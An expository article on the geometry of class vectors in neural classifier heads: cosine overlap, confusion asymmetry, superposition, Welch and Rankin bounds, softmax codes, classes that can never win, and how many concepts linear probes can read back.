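# Overlap between class vectors in neural classifiers: how many concepts fit, and whether overlap predicts confusion

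## Class vectors, cosine similarity and confusion

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of classes. Training adjusts its numerical weights, often millions of them, until it labels a large set of examples well. The program works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last step usually multiplies the final list by one set of weights per class, adds up the results for each class, and picks the class with the highest total. Each set of weights is a vector, an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and any two arrows form an angle. Researchers often take a small angle to mean that the network represents the two classes similarly, which can lead them to expect that it will confuse the two. Whether that follows depends on what the angle measures.

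### From hidden state to answer

The list of numbers that reaches the last step is the hidden state, written h. It has d entries, one for each unit in the layer below, so h is a point in a space of d dimensions. The last step itself is the linear head. For each class i it holds a class vector wᵢ, also with d entries, and a single number bᵢ, the bias. From these it computes the score of the class, its logit:

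zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The bias raises or lowers its class's score by the same amount for every input.

Logits can be negative or greater than 1, so they cannot serve as probabilities. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of an image whose logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so a program that only has to output a label can skip it and pick the class with the largest logit.

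The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities. Chicken's logit is 1.2 higher than cat's, so chicken is about 3.3 times as probable (e to the power 1.2). This kind of classifier makes a mistake exactly when another class has a higher logit than the true class.

Softmax also makes the classes compete, since one probability can rise only if others fall. That suits a task with one right answer, such as a language model's choice of the next word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, but not a photograph of a bowl of apples and oranges, where both labels are right. Engineers then treat each class as a separate yes/no question and pass each logit through its own sigmoid, a function that maps a number to the range from 0 to 1. Google's *Neural networks*, a page from a machine-learning course, compares the two designs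 on a picture of a pear. The sigmoid outputs are 0.34 for apple, 0.18 for orange, 0.84 for pear and 0.07 for grape, which add up to 1.43. The softmax outputs are 0.19, 0.12, 0.63 and 0.06, which add up to 1.

### Linear probes

This device can be used at any layer, not only the last. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers, which they called probes, to the intermediate layers of image networks and trained them without changing the network itself. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error rate fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last layer they measured. The classes become easier to separate with a linear rule as the image passes through the network.

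A linear probe can also test for a property that the network was never required to output. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, probed six frozen language models for the misconceptions behind wrong answers in school mathematics. One item asks the pupil to solve 2n + 3 ≤ 3n − 7, and the wrong answer 2 ≤ n is labelled "uses the same operation rather than the inverse". A probe choosing among 23 misconceptions picked the right one 41 to 47 percent of the time, depending on the model. Always choosing the most common misconception would score 9.6 percent. A yes/no probe for whether an answer option was correct improved much less on its baseline, scoring 74 to 79 percent when always answering "no" would score 75 percent.

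Kavuri and colleagues add that a successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden state, but not whether the model uses it. The angles between a probe's class vectors call for similar caution, because a different training method can produce different vectors from the same frozen network. *How to Probe* (2025) compares linear probes trained with softmax and sigmoid losses on frozen image networks. The sigmoid probes gave better explanations of the networks' outputs, which the researchers found surprising because the underlying features had not changed.

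### The angle between two class vectors

Why would anyone compare class vectors in the first place? Because a class vector resembles a portrait of its class. It has large positive entries where the hidden states of that class tend to be large, and *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) accordingly describes it as a kind of prototype. Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, treat it as a template and compare templates by their cosine similarity:

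cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) = (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

The double bars denote a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors), to −1 for opposite ones. Filus and Żarski point out that the method also takes little computation, since it needs only the weights and no test images.

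The cosine similarity of two class vectors is their overlap, and its size without the sign is their absolute overlap. Two class vectors are near-parallel if their overlap is close to 1, say 0.9 or more, and near-orthogonal if their absolute overlap is below some small tolerance, such as 0.1. Suppose a head with three dimensions has these class vectors:

| Class | Class vector | Length |
|---|---|---|
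| cat | (4, 3, 0) | 5 |
| dog | (3, 4, 0) | 5 |
| truck | (4, −4, 7) | 9 |

For cat and dog, the dot product is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24. Dividing by 5 × 5 gives an overlap of 0.96, or an angle of about 16 degrees, so the vectors are nearly parallel. For cat and truck, the dot product is 16 − 12 + 0 = 4. Dividing by 5 × 9 gives an overlap of 0.09, or an angle of about 85 degrees, so the vectors are nearly orthogonal. Dog and truck have an overlap of −0.09.

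If an image produces the hidden state (1, 0.5, 0) and all biases are zero, the logits are 5.5 for cat, 5 for dog and 2 for truck, so the classifier predicts cat. Doubling the length of dog's class vector, to (6, 8, 0), raises dog's logit to 10 and changes the prediction to dog. Dog's overlap with cat is 48 / (5 × 10), still 0.96, because the extra length cancels. Keeping dog's original vector but giving dog a bias of 1 raises its logit to 6, which also beats cat. This changes no overlaps, since the formula does not include the bias. Two heads with identical overlaps can therefore label the same image differently. The formula does not include the hidden state either, so an overlap gives no direct information about which inputs the classifier will receive.

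### Confusion and its direction

Measuring mistakes, unlike measuring angles, does require test examples. A confusion matrix is a table of counts with one row for each true class and one column for each label the classifier gave. Here is an invented one, for 100 test images of each class:

| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| dog | 7 | 92 | 1 |
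| truck | 1 | 0 | 99 |

The diagonal of the confusion matrix counts the correctly labeled examples. The confusion of class i with class j is the share of class i examples that the classifier labels as class j, calculated by dividing the entry in row i, column j by the total for row i. The confusion of cat with dog is 18 percent, and the confusion of dog with cat is 7 percent.

Such lopsided confusion is common. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) reports that, in a test, its system labelled 45 of 1,416 passenger cars as SUVs (3.2 percent) and 26 of 1,984 SUVs as passenger cars (1.3 percent). The gap was wider for pickups. The system labelled 12 of 217 pickups as SUVs (about 5.5 percent) and 5 of the 1,984 SUVs as pickups (about 0.3 percent). Twelve errors are too few to give a reliable ratio, but the direction is fairly clear.

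Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, compared confusion in people and image networks on a larger scale, using photographs from 16 categories distorted in twelve ways. Confusion was asymmetric, meaning that one class was mistaken for the other more often than the reverse, in 71 percent of class pairs for people and 54 percent for the networks. In those pairs, the two rates differed by an average of 4 percentage points for people and 14 for the networks. The networks' wrong answers tended to fall into a few categories.

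A cosine cannot reproduce any of this because swapping wᵢ and wⱼ does not change its value. Cat and dog have a single overlap, 0.96, but two confusion rates in the table above. At best, overlap could predict a score that combines both directions of confusion. *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (2019) uses such a score. For example, it averages the rate at which violins are classified as cellos and the rate at which cellos are classified as violins.

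The same work needs a second definition of confusion for classifiers that can give several labels at once. In these classifiers, confusion means reporting an absent object along with one that is present, such as reporting both a computer mouse and a keyboard when the image contains a mouse but no keyboard. Each label has a separate yes/no output, so the wrong label is a false alarm that depends on whether its logit crosses its own threshold, not on whether it exceeds the logit for the correct label.

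### Storing a concept and reading it out

A class vector is used to read a concept out of the hidden state. It can differ from the direction that the concept adds to the hidden state when it is present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the two separate names. Each concept has a representation vector a, and the hidden state h is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its concept in the text. Each concept also has a probe vector b, and the dot product b · h is meant to recover that strength, so a class vector is a probe vector.

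Their illustration has two concepts, cat and happy, in a plane. One set of numbers that fits it has representation vectors (1, 0) for cat and (1, 1) for happy, which are 45 degrees apart, and probe vectors (1, −1) for cat and (0, 1) for happy. A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 then has the hidden state 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3). The cat probe returns 5 − 3 = 2 and the happy probe returns 3, so the probes recover both strengths exactly.

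This works although the representation vectors are far from orthogonal, because each probe vector is orthogonal to the *other* concept's representation vector. One concept's probe vector responding to another concept's representation vector is called interference, and here it is zero. Garg and colleagues show that accurate reading depends on keeping interference low, and that overlap between two representation vectors, or between two probe vectors, does not by itself make reading inaccurate. Here the representation vectors have a cosine of 0.71, so someone who saw only those would judge cat and happy to be fairly similar, while someone who saw only the probe vectors, whose cosine is −0.71, would judge them to be nearly opposites.

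A hidden state with n dimensions has room for only n mutually orthogonal directions, but a network may have to represent far more than n concepts. Superposition is the storage of more concepts than dimensions, along directions that are not all orthogonal. The drawback, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains, is that when the directions are only almost orthogonal, the presence of one concept looks like the slight presence of others.

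Some overlap is therefore unavoidable once concepts outnumber dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of concepts that fit before interference makes them unreadable can grow exponentially with d, provided that few are active at once. Because class vectors can overlap for lack of room as well as because the classes are alike, a high overlap between two classes may not predict that the model confuses them. The two are correlated in standard image classifiers, and *Redesigning the classification layer by randomizing the class representation vectors* (2020) plots misclassifications against the cosine directly, but the three-class head's answer in the example above changed twice while its overlaps stayed the same.

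## How many directions fit in a space of given dimension

At most d mutually orthogonal directions fit in d dimensions, and the coordinate axes reach this limit. The limit holds because mutually orthogonal vectors are linearly independent (none is a sum of multiples of the others), and d dimensions hold at most d independent vectors. A language model with 4,096 entries in its hidden state could give orthogonal class vectors to only 4,096 of the roughly 50,000 tokens (words and word pieces) in a typical vocabulary. Far more directions fit if the angles between them may differ slightly from 90 degrees.

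### Directions drawn at random

Suppose we choose each of the d entries of a vector by coin toss, 1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails. Every such vector has length 1, because the squares of its d entries are each 1/d and add up to 1. The overlap of two such vectors is therefore their dot product, a sum of d terms that each equal 1/d or −1/d with equal probability. The sum has mean 0 and variance d × 1/d² = 1/d, so its typical size is 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

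A tolerance of 0.1 lies 6.4 standard deviations away from zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent bounded terms, limits how often such a sum strays so far:

P(|overlap| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is about 2.6 in a billion. That covers one pair, and N vectors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance that any pair breaks the tolerance is therefore less than N² exp(−dε²/2), which is at most one half as long as

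N ≤ exp(dε²/4) / √2

A random draw of that many vectors succeeds at least half the time, so a set with every absolute overlap below ε must exist. For 4,096 dimensions the formula gives these numbers:

| Tolerance ε | Directions guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 |
| 0.1 | about 20,000 |
| 0.2 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The first row is absurdly low, given that the axes already supply 4,096 directions with no overlap at all. The random argument only overtakes the axes at a tolerance of about 0.092. Beyond that point the number explodes, and it grows exponentially with d: at a tolerance of 0.1, going from 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions raises the guarantee from about 20,000 to about 550 million. (How small the tolerance has to be in practice depends on how many concepts are active at once.)

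Papers on superposition usually cite the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma for this fact, though the lemma is more general. For any k points in a space of any dimension, it guarantees a linear map into d dimensions that nearly preserves all the distances between them, provided that d is at least C ln k / ε² for some constant C. If the points are orthogonal unit vectors, preserving their distances means keeping the angles between them close to 90 degrees. The usual proof picks the map at random, which turns the k orthogonal vectors into k random vectors, so for this purpose it is nearly the same as the coin-toss argument, which corresponds to C = 4, apart from the factor √2.

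Both results are lower bounds. They guarantee that at least a certain number of directions fits, but more may fit. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) instead treats the lemma as an upper bound. With C = 8 and a tolerance of 0.0645, estimated from the token vectors of Llama 2 7B (a language model with 4,096 dimensions), the formula gives about 8 directions, while the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Guha concludes that trained vectors far exceed the lemma's bound, but a guarantee of at least 8 directions is consistent with 32,000.

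### The smallest overlap that geometry allows

A real limit from the other side exists too. Take N vectors of length 1 and write all their overlaps into an N × N table, with 1s on the diagonal. Because the vectors lie in d dimensions, this matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches its characteristic directions), and they add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is N. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal, each N/d, and then it is N²/d. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal leaves at least N²/d − N for the other N(N − 1) entries. Their mean square is therefore at least (N − d) / (d(N − 1)), and the largest absolute overlap cannot lie below the square root of the mean square:

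max |overlap| ≥ √[(N − d) / (d(N − 1))]

This limit, called the Welch bound, is √(45,904 / (4,096 × 49,999)), or about 0.015, for 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. At least one pair must overlap by that much or more, however training arranges the vectors. When N is much larger than d, the bound approaches 1/√d, which is also the typical overlap of random vectors. In this example, the mean squared overlap of random vectors is 0.000244, within 10 percent of the minimum possible value of 0.000224, so careful arrangement can mainly reduce the overlap of the worst pair.

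A set of vectors reaches the Welch bound only if every pair has the same absolute overlap. Such a set is called an equiangular tight frame. Examples include three vectors at 120 degrees in a plane, with absolute overlap 0.5, and six vectors along the lines through opposite corners of an icosahedron, with absolute overlap 0.447. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) points out that a frame of this kind in d dimensions can have at most d(d + 1)/2 vectors. Each vector w yields a symmetric d × d matrix whose entries are the products of pairs of entries of w. If all the vectors have the same absolute overlap, below 1, these matrices are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than the d(d + 1)/2 free entries in a symmetric d × d matrix. In 4,096 dimensions the limit is about 8.4 million, far larger than any vocabulary. However, a frame doesn't always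 exist at sizes within the limit. In four dimensions the limit is ten vectors, but no equiangular tight frame of ten exists.

How close can an actual search come to the bound? Here Guha's simulations are useful. For the random case Guha drew 1,000 sets of random vectors for each combination of size and dimension and kept the set whose worst pair was best. For the optimised case, gradient descent pushed up to 32,000 vectors apart in up to 4,096 dimensions. The worst overlap then closely followed √(1.29 ln(k/d) / d) for k vectors, which correctly falls to zero at k = d. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the different results compare as follows:

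| Arrangement | Largest absolute overlap |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed by the coin-toss argument | 0.102 |
| Best of 1,000 random draws (Guha's fitted formula) | 0.088 |
| After optimisation (Guha's fitted formula) | 0.025 |
| Welch bound | 0.015 |

Optimisation cuts the worst overlap to less than a third of the random value, and it can't go much lower. For a tolerance ε well above 1/√d, the Welch bound doesn't limit the number of vectors, because it levels off as vectors are added. A theorem by Noga Alon, which Garg and colleagues use in their own lower bound, limits the number in that case to roughly exp(c dε² ln(1/ε)), for some constant c. Exponential growth is therefore close to the true answer.

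### Opposite directions and competing classes

So far, overlaps of −0.5 and 0.5 have counted as equally bad. This is right for concepts that can be present together, since overlap of either sign distorts the reading. But classes in a softmax head compete for a single answer, so negative overlap helps, because a hidden state that points along one class vector lowers the logit of the other. For example, three vectors at 120 degrees to each other are far from orthogonal, but they separate three classes as well as possible.

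The average signed overlap between K unit vectors is at least −1/(K − 1). This is because the squared length of their sum, which cannot be negative, equals K plus the sum of the K(K − 1) overlaps between ordered pairs. Every pair can have this minimum overlap if K is at most d + 1. The vectors then point to the corners of a regular simplex, which is a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three. Many image classifiers move toward this arrangement during training. Its advantage over orthogonal vectors shrinks as classes are added, because the overlap between each pair goes from −0.5 for three classes to −0.11 for ten and −0.001 for a thousand.

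A simplex in d dimensions holds at most d + 1 unit vectors. With d + 2 or more, some pair must have an overlap of at least 0, and the largest overlap can stay at 0 only up to 2d vectors. This is Rankin's bound. The simplest arrangement that attains it with 2d vectors is the orthoplex, which uses both directions along every axis. In three dimensions, its six vectors point to the corners of an octahedron. A head with 4,096 dimensions could thus hold 8,192 classes with no positive overlap.

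Between d + 2 and 2d classes, the best arrangement is not unique. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) describes all the possibilities and gives the example of six classes in four dimensions. One solution puts a tetrahedron in three of the dimensions and a pair of opposite vectors in the fourth. Another puts a triangle in each of two orthogonal planes. The largest overlap is 0 in both, but their negative overlaps differ. The first has six pairs at −1/3 and one at −1, while the second has six pairs at −1/2. The first gives a lower training loss at low temperatures and the second at high ones, where the temperature is a number by which some heads divide every logit before softmax.

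### Softmax codes, and a hundred classes on a circle

With more than 2d classes, some positive overlaps are unavoidable, and the question becomes how far each class's logit can exceed all the others at once. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this using the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of a set of vectors. For points in a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A softmax code arranges unit vectors to make the smallest distance from any one vector to the convex hull of the others as large as possible. For each class, the distance from its vector to that hull equals the largest lead, in logits, that a hidden state of length 1 can give the class over its closest rival.

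Jiang and colleagues prove that the optimal class vectors form a softmax code as the temperature approaches zero. The proof assumes that all vectors have length 1 and that training can place the hidden states anywhere. Training cannot place them quite so freely in real networks, but a ResNet-18 image network with 100 classes and only 10 dimensions did approach the optimal distance when the temperature was low. For up to d + 1 classes, the softmax code is the simplex. From d + 2 to 2d classes, the optimal distance is 1, and the orthoplex attains it. In two dimensions, the vectors are spaced evenly around a circle.

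Even two dimensions can hold many classes that each have the highest logit for some hidden state, but the margins are small. Suppose 100 class vectors of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, 3.6 degrees apart. Neighbours have an overlap of cos 3.6° = 0.998, so they are nearly parallel. If the hidden state equals the vector of class k, class k still has the highest logit, at 1, while its neighbours have 0.998. The same holds for each of the 100 classes, and it would hold for a million. With 100 classes, the margin is only about 0.002. A hidden state 1,000 times longer would raise it to about 2, enough to make the right class seven times as probable as either neighbour. It would not widen the sector in which the class has the highest logit, which extends 1.8 degrees to each side of its vector.

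In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove the general version for language models: two dimensions are enough to give the right token the highest probability, for a vocabulary of any size. More dimensions allow a larger margin. According to Jiang and colleagues, the dimension needed for a given margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. When they varied the dimension of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, its test accuracy closely tracked the optimal distance.

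Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the arrangement with the widest margin also has the smallest maximum overlap. They proved this for two dimensions and for up to d + 1 classes, and Alcala and colleagues proved it for up to 2d classes. It remains unproven for a vocabulary many times larger than d.

The ideal arrangement doesn't determine which class gets which vector. Jiang and colleagues trained a network with two-dimensional class vectors on cats, dogs, automobiles and trucks, for which the ideal is four vectors, each at right angles to its neighbors. In all five runs, cat and dog ended up next to each other. When they fixed the vectors in advance, test accuracy was lower with cat and dog opposite each other (89.95 percent, with an overlap of −1, the lowest possible) than in the two arrangements with them side by side (91.90 and 92.13 percent, with an overlap of 0).

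Two further limits apply even where every class can win. The first is on how many classes can tie for first place. After "I like", for example, a language model may need to give several tokens a high probability. On the circle, only two neighbouring classes can share first place. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that the dimension must grow linearly with the number of tokens that have to share first place.

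The second limit is that training has to find the arrangement. Godey and Artzi tested this with an artificial language in which every sentence repeats one symbol. Two dimensions are enough for this in principle, but they trained a model with 576, using 41 million tokens and vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and at the largest size no learning rate they tried worked properly. They attribute this to the head, which compresses the corrections for every token in the vocabulary into a few hundred dimensions before passing them back to the earlier layers. In real language models, they found that this loses 95 to 99 percent of the correction's size. In the artificial language, however, a larger vocabulary also meant fewer examples per symbol, about 300 instead of 40,000, which could explain the difficulty too. A second experiment avoids this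 problem by comparing eight language models with the same vocabulary, data and inner layers but different numbers of dimensions available to the head. The model with 4,096 dimensions reached the final loss of the model with 32 about 16 times faster.

### Classes that can never win

Every class on the circle has the highest logit for some hidden state because all the class vectors have the same length. When lengths differ, a class can fail to have the highest logit for any hidden state. For example, a head without biases could have the class vectors (4, 0) for A, (−2, 3) for B, (−2, −3) for C and (1, 0) for D. D's vector is half of A's plus a quarter each of B's and C's, so for every hidden state, D's logit is the same weighted average of the other three logits. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so D's logit can never be higher than all three.

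Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved this for any class vector inside the convex hull of the others, and searched small language models for words with such vectors. In one type of model, they flagged 6,155 words at 50 dimensions and 2,064 at 200. They also recorded the highest probability each word reached anywhere in the training text. At 200 dimensions, this averaged 0.1 percent for the best 500 flagged words and 99 percent for the best 500 of the remaining words. The flagged words tended to have short vectors, as the geometry would suggest. The search was approximate, and they could check it against an exact method only up to ten dimensions.

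Biases also affect which classes can win. If D has a bias of 1 and the others have none, D wins at the hidden state (0, 0), where every other class scores 0. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) therefore built an exact test that includes biases. For class t to beat class i, the hidden state must lie on one side of a flat boundary. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, determines whether any hidden state meets this condition for every other class i. This is slow for a whole vocabulary, so they first use a quicker search to handle the easy tokens.

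Grivas and colleagues found no tokens that could never receive the highest score in the seven language models they tested, including BERT and GPT-2. They did find such tokens in 13 of 143 translation models, all from a single collection of 32 models with 512 dimensions. Nearly all the affected tokens were rare items such as single characters and odd strings of symbols, and only two were recognisable word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same code found no such tokens in two more language models. The problem seems to occur mostly in low dimensions. Grivas and colleagues expect no class to have it above about 30 dimensions in a head with 10,000 classes and random weights.

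Classes that can never win are rare, but they matter for the link between overlap and confusion because such a class need not overlap much with any other. Consider a head without biases that has 400 dimensions and 800 class vectors of length 1, one in each direction along every axis. Add one more class vector whose entries are all 0.002. Its overlap with each of the others is 0.05 or −0.05. Its logit is 0.002 times the sum of the hidden state's entries, which is at most 0.8 times the largest absolute value among those entries. One of the axis classes has a logit equal to that largest absolute value, so the classifier mislabels every example of the added class, even though no signed overlap in this head exceeds 0.05.

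### Overlaps in language-model heads

Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between every pair of class vectors in the heads of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia language models, which ranged from about 100 million to about 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d. Liu and colleagues describe the data as "quite noisy" and did not fit a line.

They had expected this from a small artificial network that stores many concepts in few dimensions. In that network, the frequent concepts ended up with long vectors whose mean squared overlap matched the Welch bound. There were about d²/2 of these concepts, close to the limit for equiangular tight frames, and the vectors for rarer concepts had larger overlaps. The evidence for language models is weaker because random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so the measurement is equally consistent with a careful arrangement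 and with almost none.

The 1/d rule also doesn't hold for every model. Guha computed the similarities between input token vectors in dozens of open models and found two groups. In the first, the similarities cluster around zero, while in the second their average is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. A mean of 0.1 implies a mean squared overlap of at least 0.01, about 20 times 1/d for a model with 2,048 dimensions. Nearly all the models in the second group use the same vectors for input and output, so their input vectors are also their class vectors.

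For the group near zero, Guha estimates how many directions each model has room for, including 40 million for Llama 2 7B. The estimate uses the mean similarity plus two standard deviations as the model's tolerance, and extends the formula for optimised vectors far beyond the 32,000 vectors on which Guha tested it. This tolerance is not a maximum, since about 2 percent of pairs in a bell-shaped distribution lie above it, which for this vocabulary would be more than 11 million pairs. The estimate is also very sensitive to the tolerance. At 8,192 dimensions, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies the estimate by almost a million. Guha reports that larger models have smaller tolerances and suggests, among other explanations, that they may have less capacity in exchange for more stability. Random vectors would show the same trend, because their overlaps shrink as 1/√d as the dimension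 d grows.

Averaging overlap over a whole vocabulary can also hide the pairs most relevant to confusion. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion pairs. If 10,000 of them had an overlap of 0.9, the mean squared overlap in a head with 4,096 dimensions would rise by less than 3 percent.

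## Storing many concepts and reading them back

In 4,096 dimensions, about 20,000 directions fit with the absolute overlap between any two below 0.1. Whether a network could use them all for concepts depends on how many concepts occur in the same input. If a text contains one concept at strength 1, a probe for an absent concept reads at most 0.1, which is easy to ignore. If the text contains ten concepts at that strength, their contributions to the probe can add up to 1, as if the absent concept were fully present.

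### The interference sum

For m stored concepts with strengths zⱼ (0 for an absent concept) and representation vectors aⱼ, the hidden state is the sum

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

If the probe vector bᵢ has a length that makes bᵢ · aᵢ equal to 1, its reading of concept i is

bᵢ · h = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ), summed over all j other than i

The first term is the true strength and the rest is interference. Absent concepts drop out of the sum, so the number of terms depends on how many concepts are active, not on how many the network can store. The terms can be positive or negative, so they may cancel or add up. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, adds a term for anything in the hidden state that the listed concepts don't account for.

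### The toy model of superposition

The idea that networks accept some interference in order to store more concepts owes much to a very small network that Elhage and colleagues could inspect completely. Its input x is a list of m numbers, one for each concept. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into d dimensions and tries to restore it:

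h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the representation vectors. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so each concept's representation vector is also its probe vector. The list b holds one bias per concept, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how much errors on concept i count.

In one experiment, the network had five dimensions for 20 concepts, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, it stored only the five most important concepts, along orthogonal directions, however rarely the concepts were active. With the ReLU, it did the same when every concept was always active. As concepts became active less often, it stored more than five, first as pairs of opposite vectors and then in more crowded arrangements.

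Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which shows why sparsity matters. Two concepts, each present independently with probability p, share one dimension. Their vectors are 1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. The network reads the first concept as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are right if at most one concept is present. If both are present, h is 0 and the network reads both as 0, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only the first concept and always reading the second as 0 gives an error of p. At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.0002 for sharing and 0.01 for dropping a concept. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, or below one third if the network outputs the dropped concept's average value instead of 0.

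The best linear readout of either concept explains only half of its variance, however small p is, because the two concepts move h equally far.

With five equally important concepts in two dimensions, each active 5 percent of the time, the toy model arranges their vectors as a regular pentagon. Call them A to E in order around the circle. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, with an overlap of 0.31, and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with an overlap of −0.81. For vectors of length 1 and concepts at strength 1, the readings before the bias and the ReLU are:

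| Active concepts | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only A is active, the ReLU turns the readings of −0.81 into the correct value, 0. A negative bias can also remove the two readings of 0.31, but it lowers A's own reading, so the vectors have to be longer to compensate. Removing all the positive interference would require vectors of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45. The reading would then be correct for a concept at strength 1, but only 0.28 for one at strength 0.5. The trained network has a slight negative bias, which is a compromise between these errors.

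No bias can fix the failure in the last row of the table. B is absent, yet its reading is more than three times as high as those of A and C. The hidden state is exactly 0.62 times B's vector, so no decoder could tell this input from a weak B. Such failures are tolerable because they are rare. When each concept is active 5 percent of the time, two or more of the five are active together in only 2.3 percent of inputs.

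A concept's frequency also affects how much space its vector gets. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five concepts more frequent, the other vectors moved away from that concept's vector. When they made it rare enough, its vector shrank to zero and the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite vectors.

### What later work changed

Elhage and colleagues warned that shapes like the pentagon might be peculiar to their toy model, and Shi and colleagues report that other training objectives and data produce different shapes. The neat shapes also matter less in large networks. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model with 10,000 equally important concepts, of which 50 were active on average. With few dimensions, the concepts split into two groups, one with vectors of similar length and one with vectors close to zero, although nothing in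 the data distinguished the two groups. With more dimensions, the second group shrank until every concept had a vector.

According to their theory, this happens when d reaches roughly E ln(m/E), where E is the average number of active concepts and m is the total number. For 50 active concepts out of 10,000, this expression is about 265, but the theory doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. Beyond this point, the interference behaves like random noise. Its variance is the product of the number of active concepts, their mean squared strength, and the mean squared overlap, which Guo and colleagues set to the minimum allowed by the Welch bound. Experiments broadly confirmed the resulting prediction that the error falls as 1/d and grows roughly as the square of E.

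Most of these experiments assume that concepts occur independently, but real concepts don't. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that a network can benefit from interference between concepts that tend to occur together. If "Christmas" and "December" have similar vectors, the presence of one raises the reading for the other, usually correctly. Positive overlap can therefore carry useful information about the data instead of being a harmful effect of crowding.

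Overlaps between unrelated concepts may mean much less. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) compared two copies of a toy model with 100 concepts in 20 dimensions, trained from different random starting points. Each concept's response to itself was strong in both copies, but the interference between different concepts in one copy was unrelated to that in the other. This suggests that, at least in this case, the overlaps arose by chance in each training run.

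### How many dimensions k active concepts need

The toy model minimises an average error. Garg and colleagues instead ask how many dimensions are needed to guarantee that every reading is within ε of the true strength. The guarantee must hold for every possible combination in which at most k of the m concepts are active, each with a strength between −1 and 1.

The number of dimensions needed to store m concepts, with at most k active at once, depends on how the network reads the hidden state. If any method is allowed, about k log(m/k) dimensions suffice. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. One such method finds all the lists of concept strengths that would produce exactly this hidden state, and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Unlike a probe, it estimates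 all the strengths together, so it can attribute part of a reading to another concept.

A linear probe has to read its concept without knowing which others are active. For this case, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions suffice. Their construction uses the same random vectors for storage and for reading, with enough dimensions to keep every absolute overlap below ε/k. At most k concepts contribute interference, each less than ε/k, so the total stays below ε. By the coin-toss argument, suitable vectors exist if

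d ≥ (2k²/ε²) × (2 ln m + ln 2)

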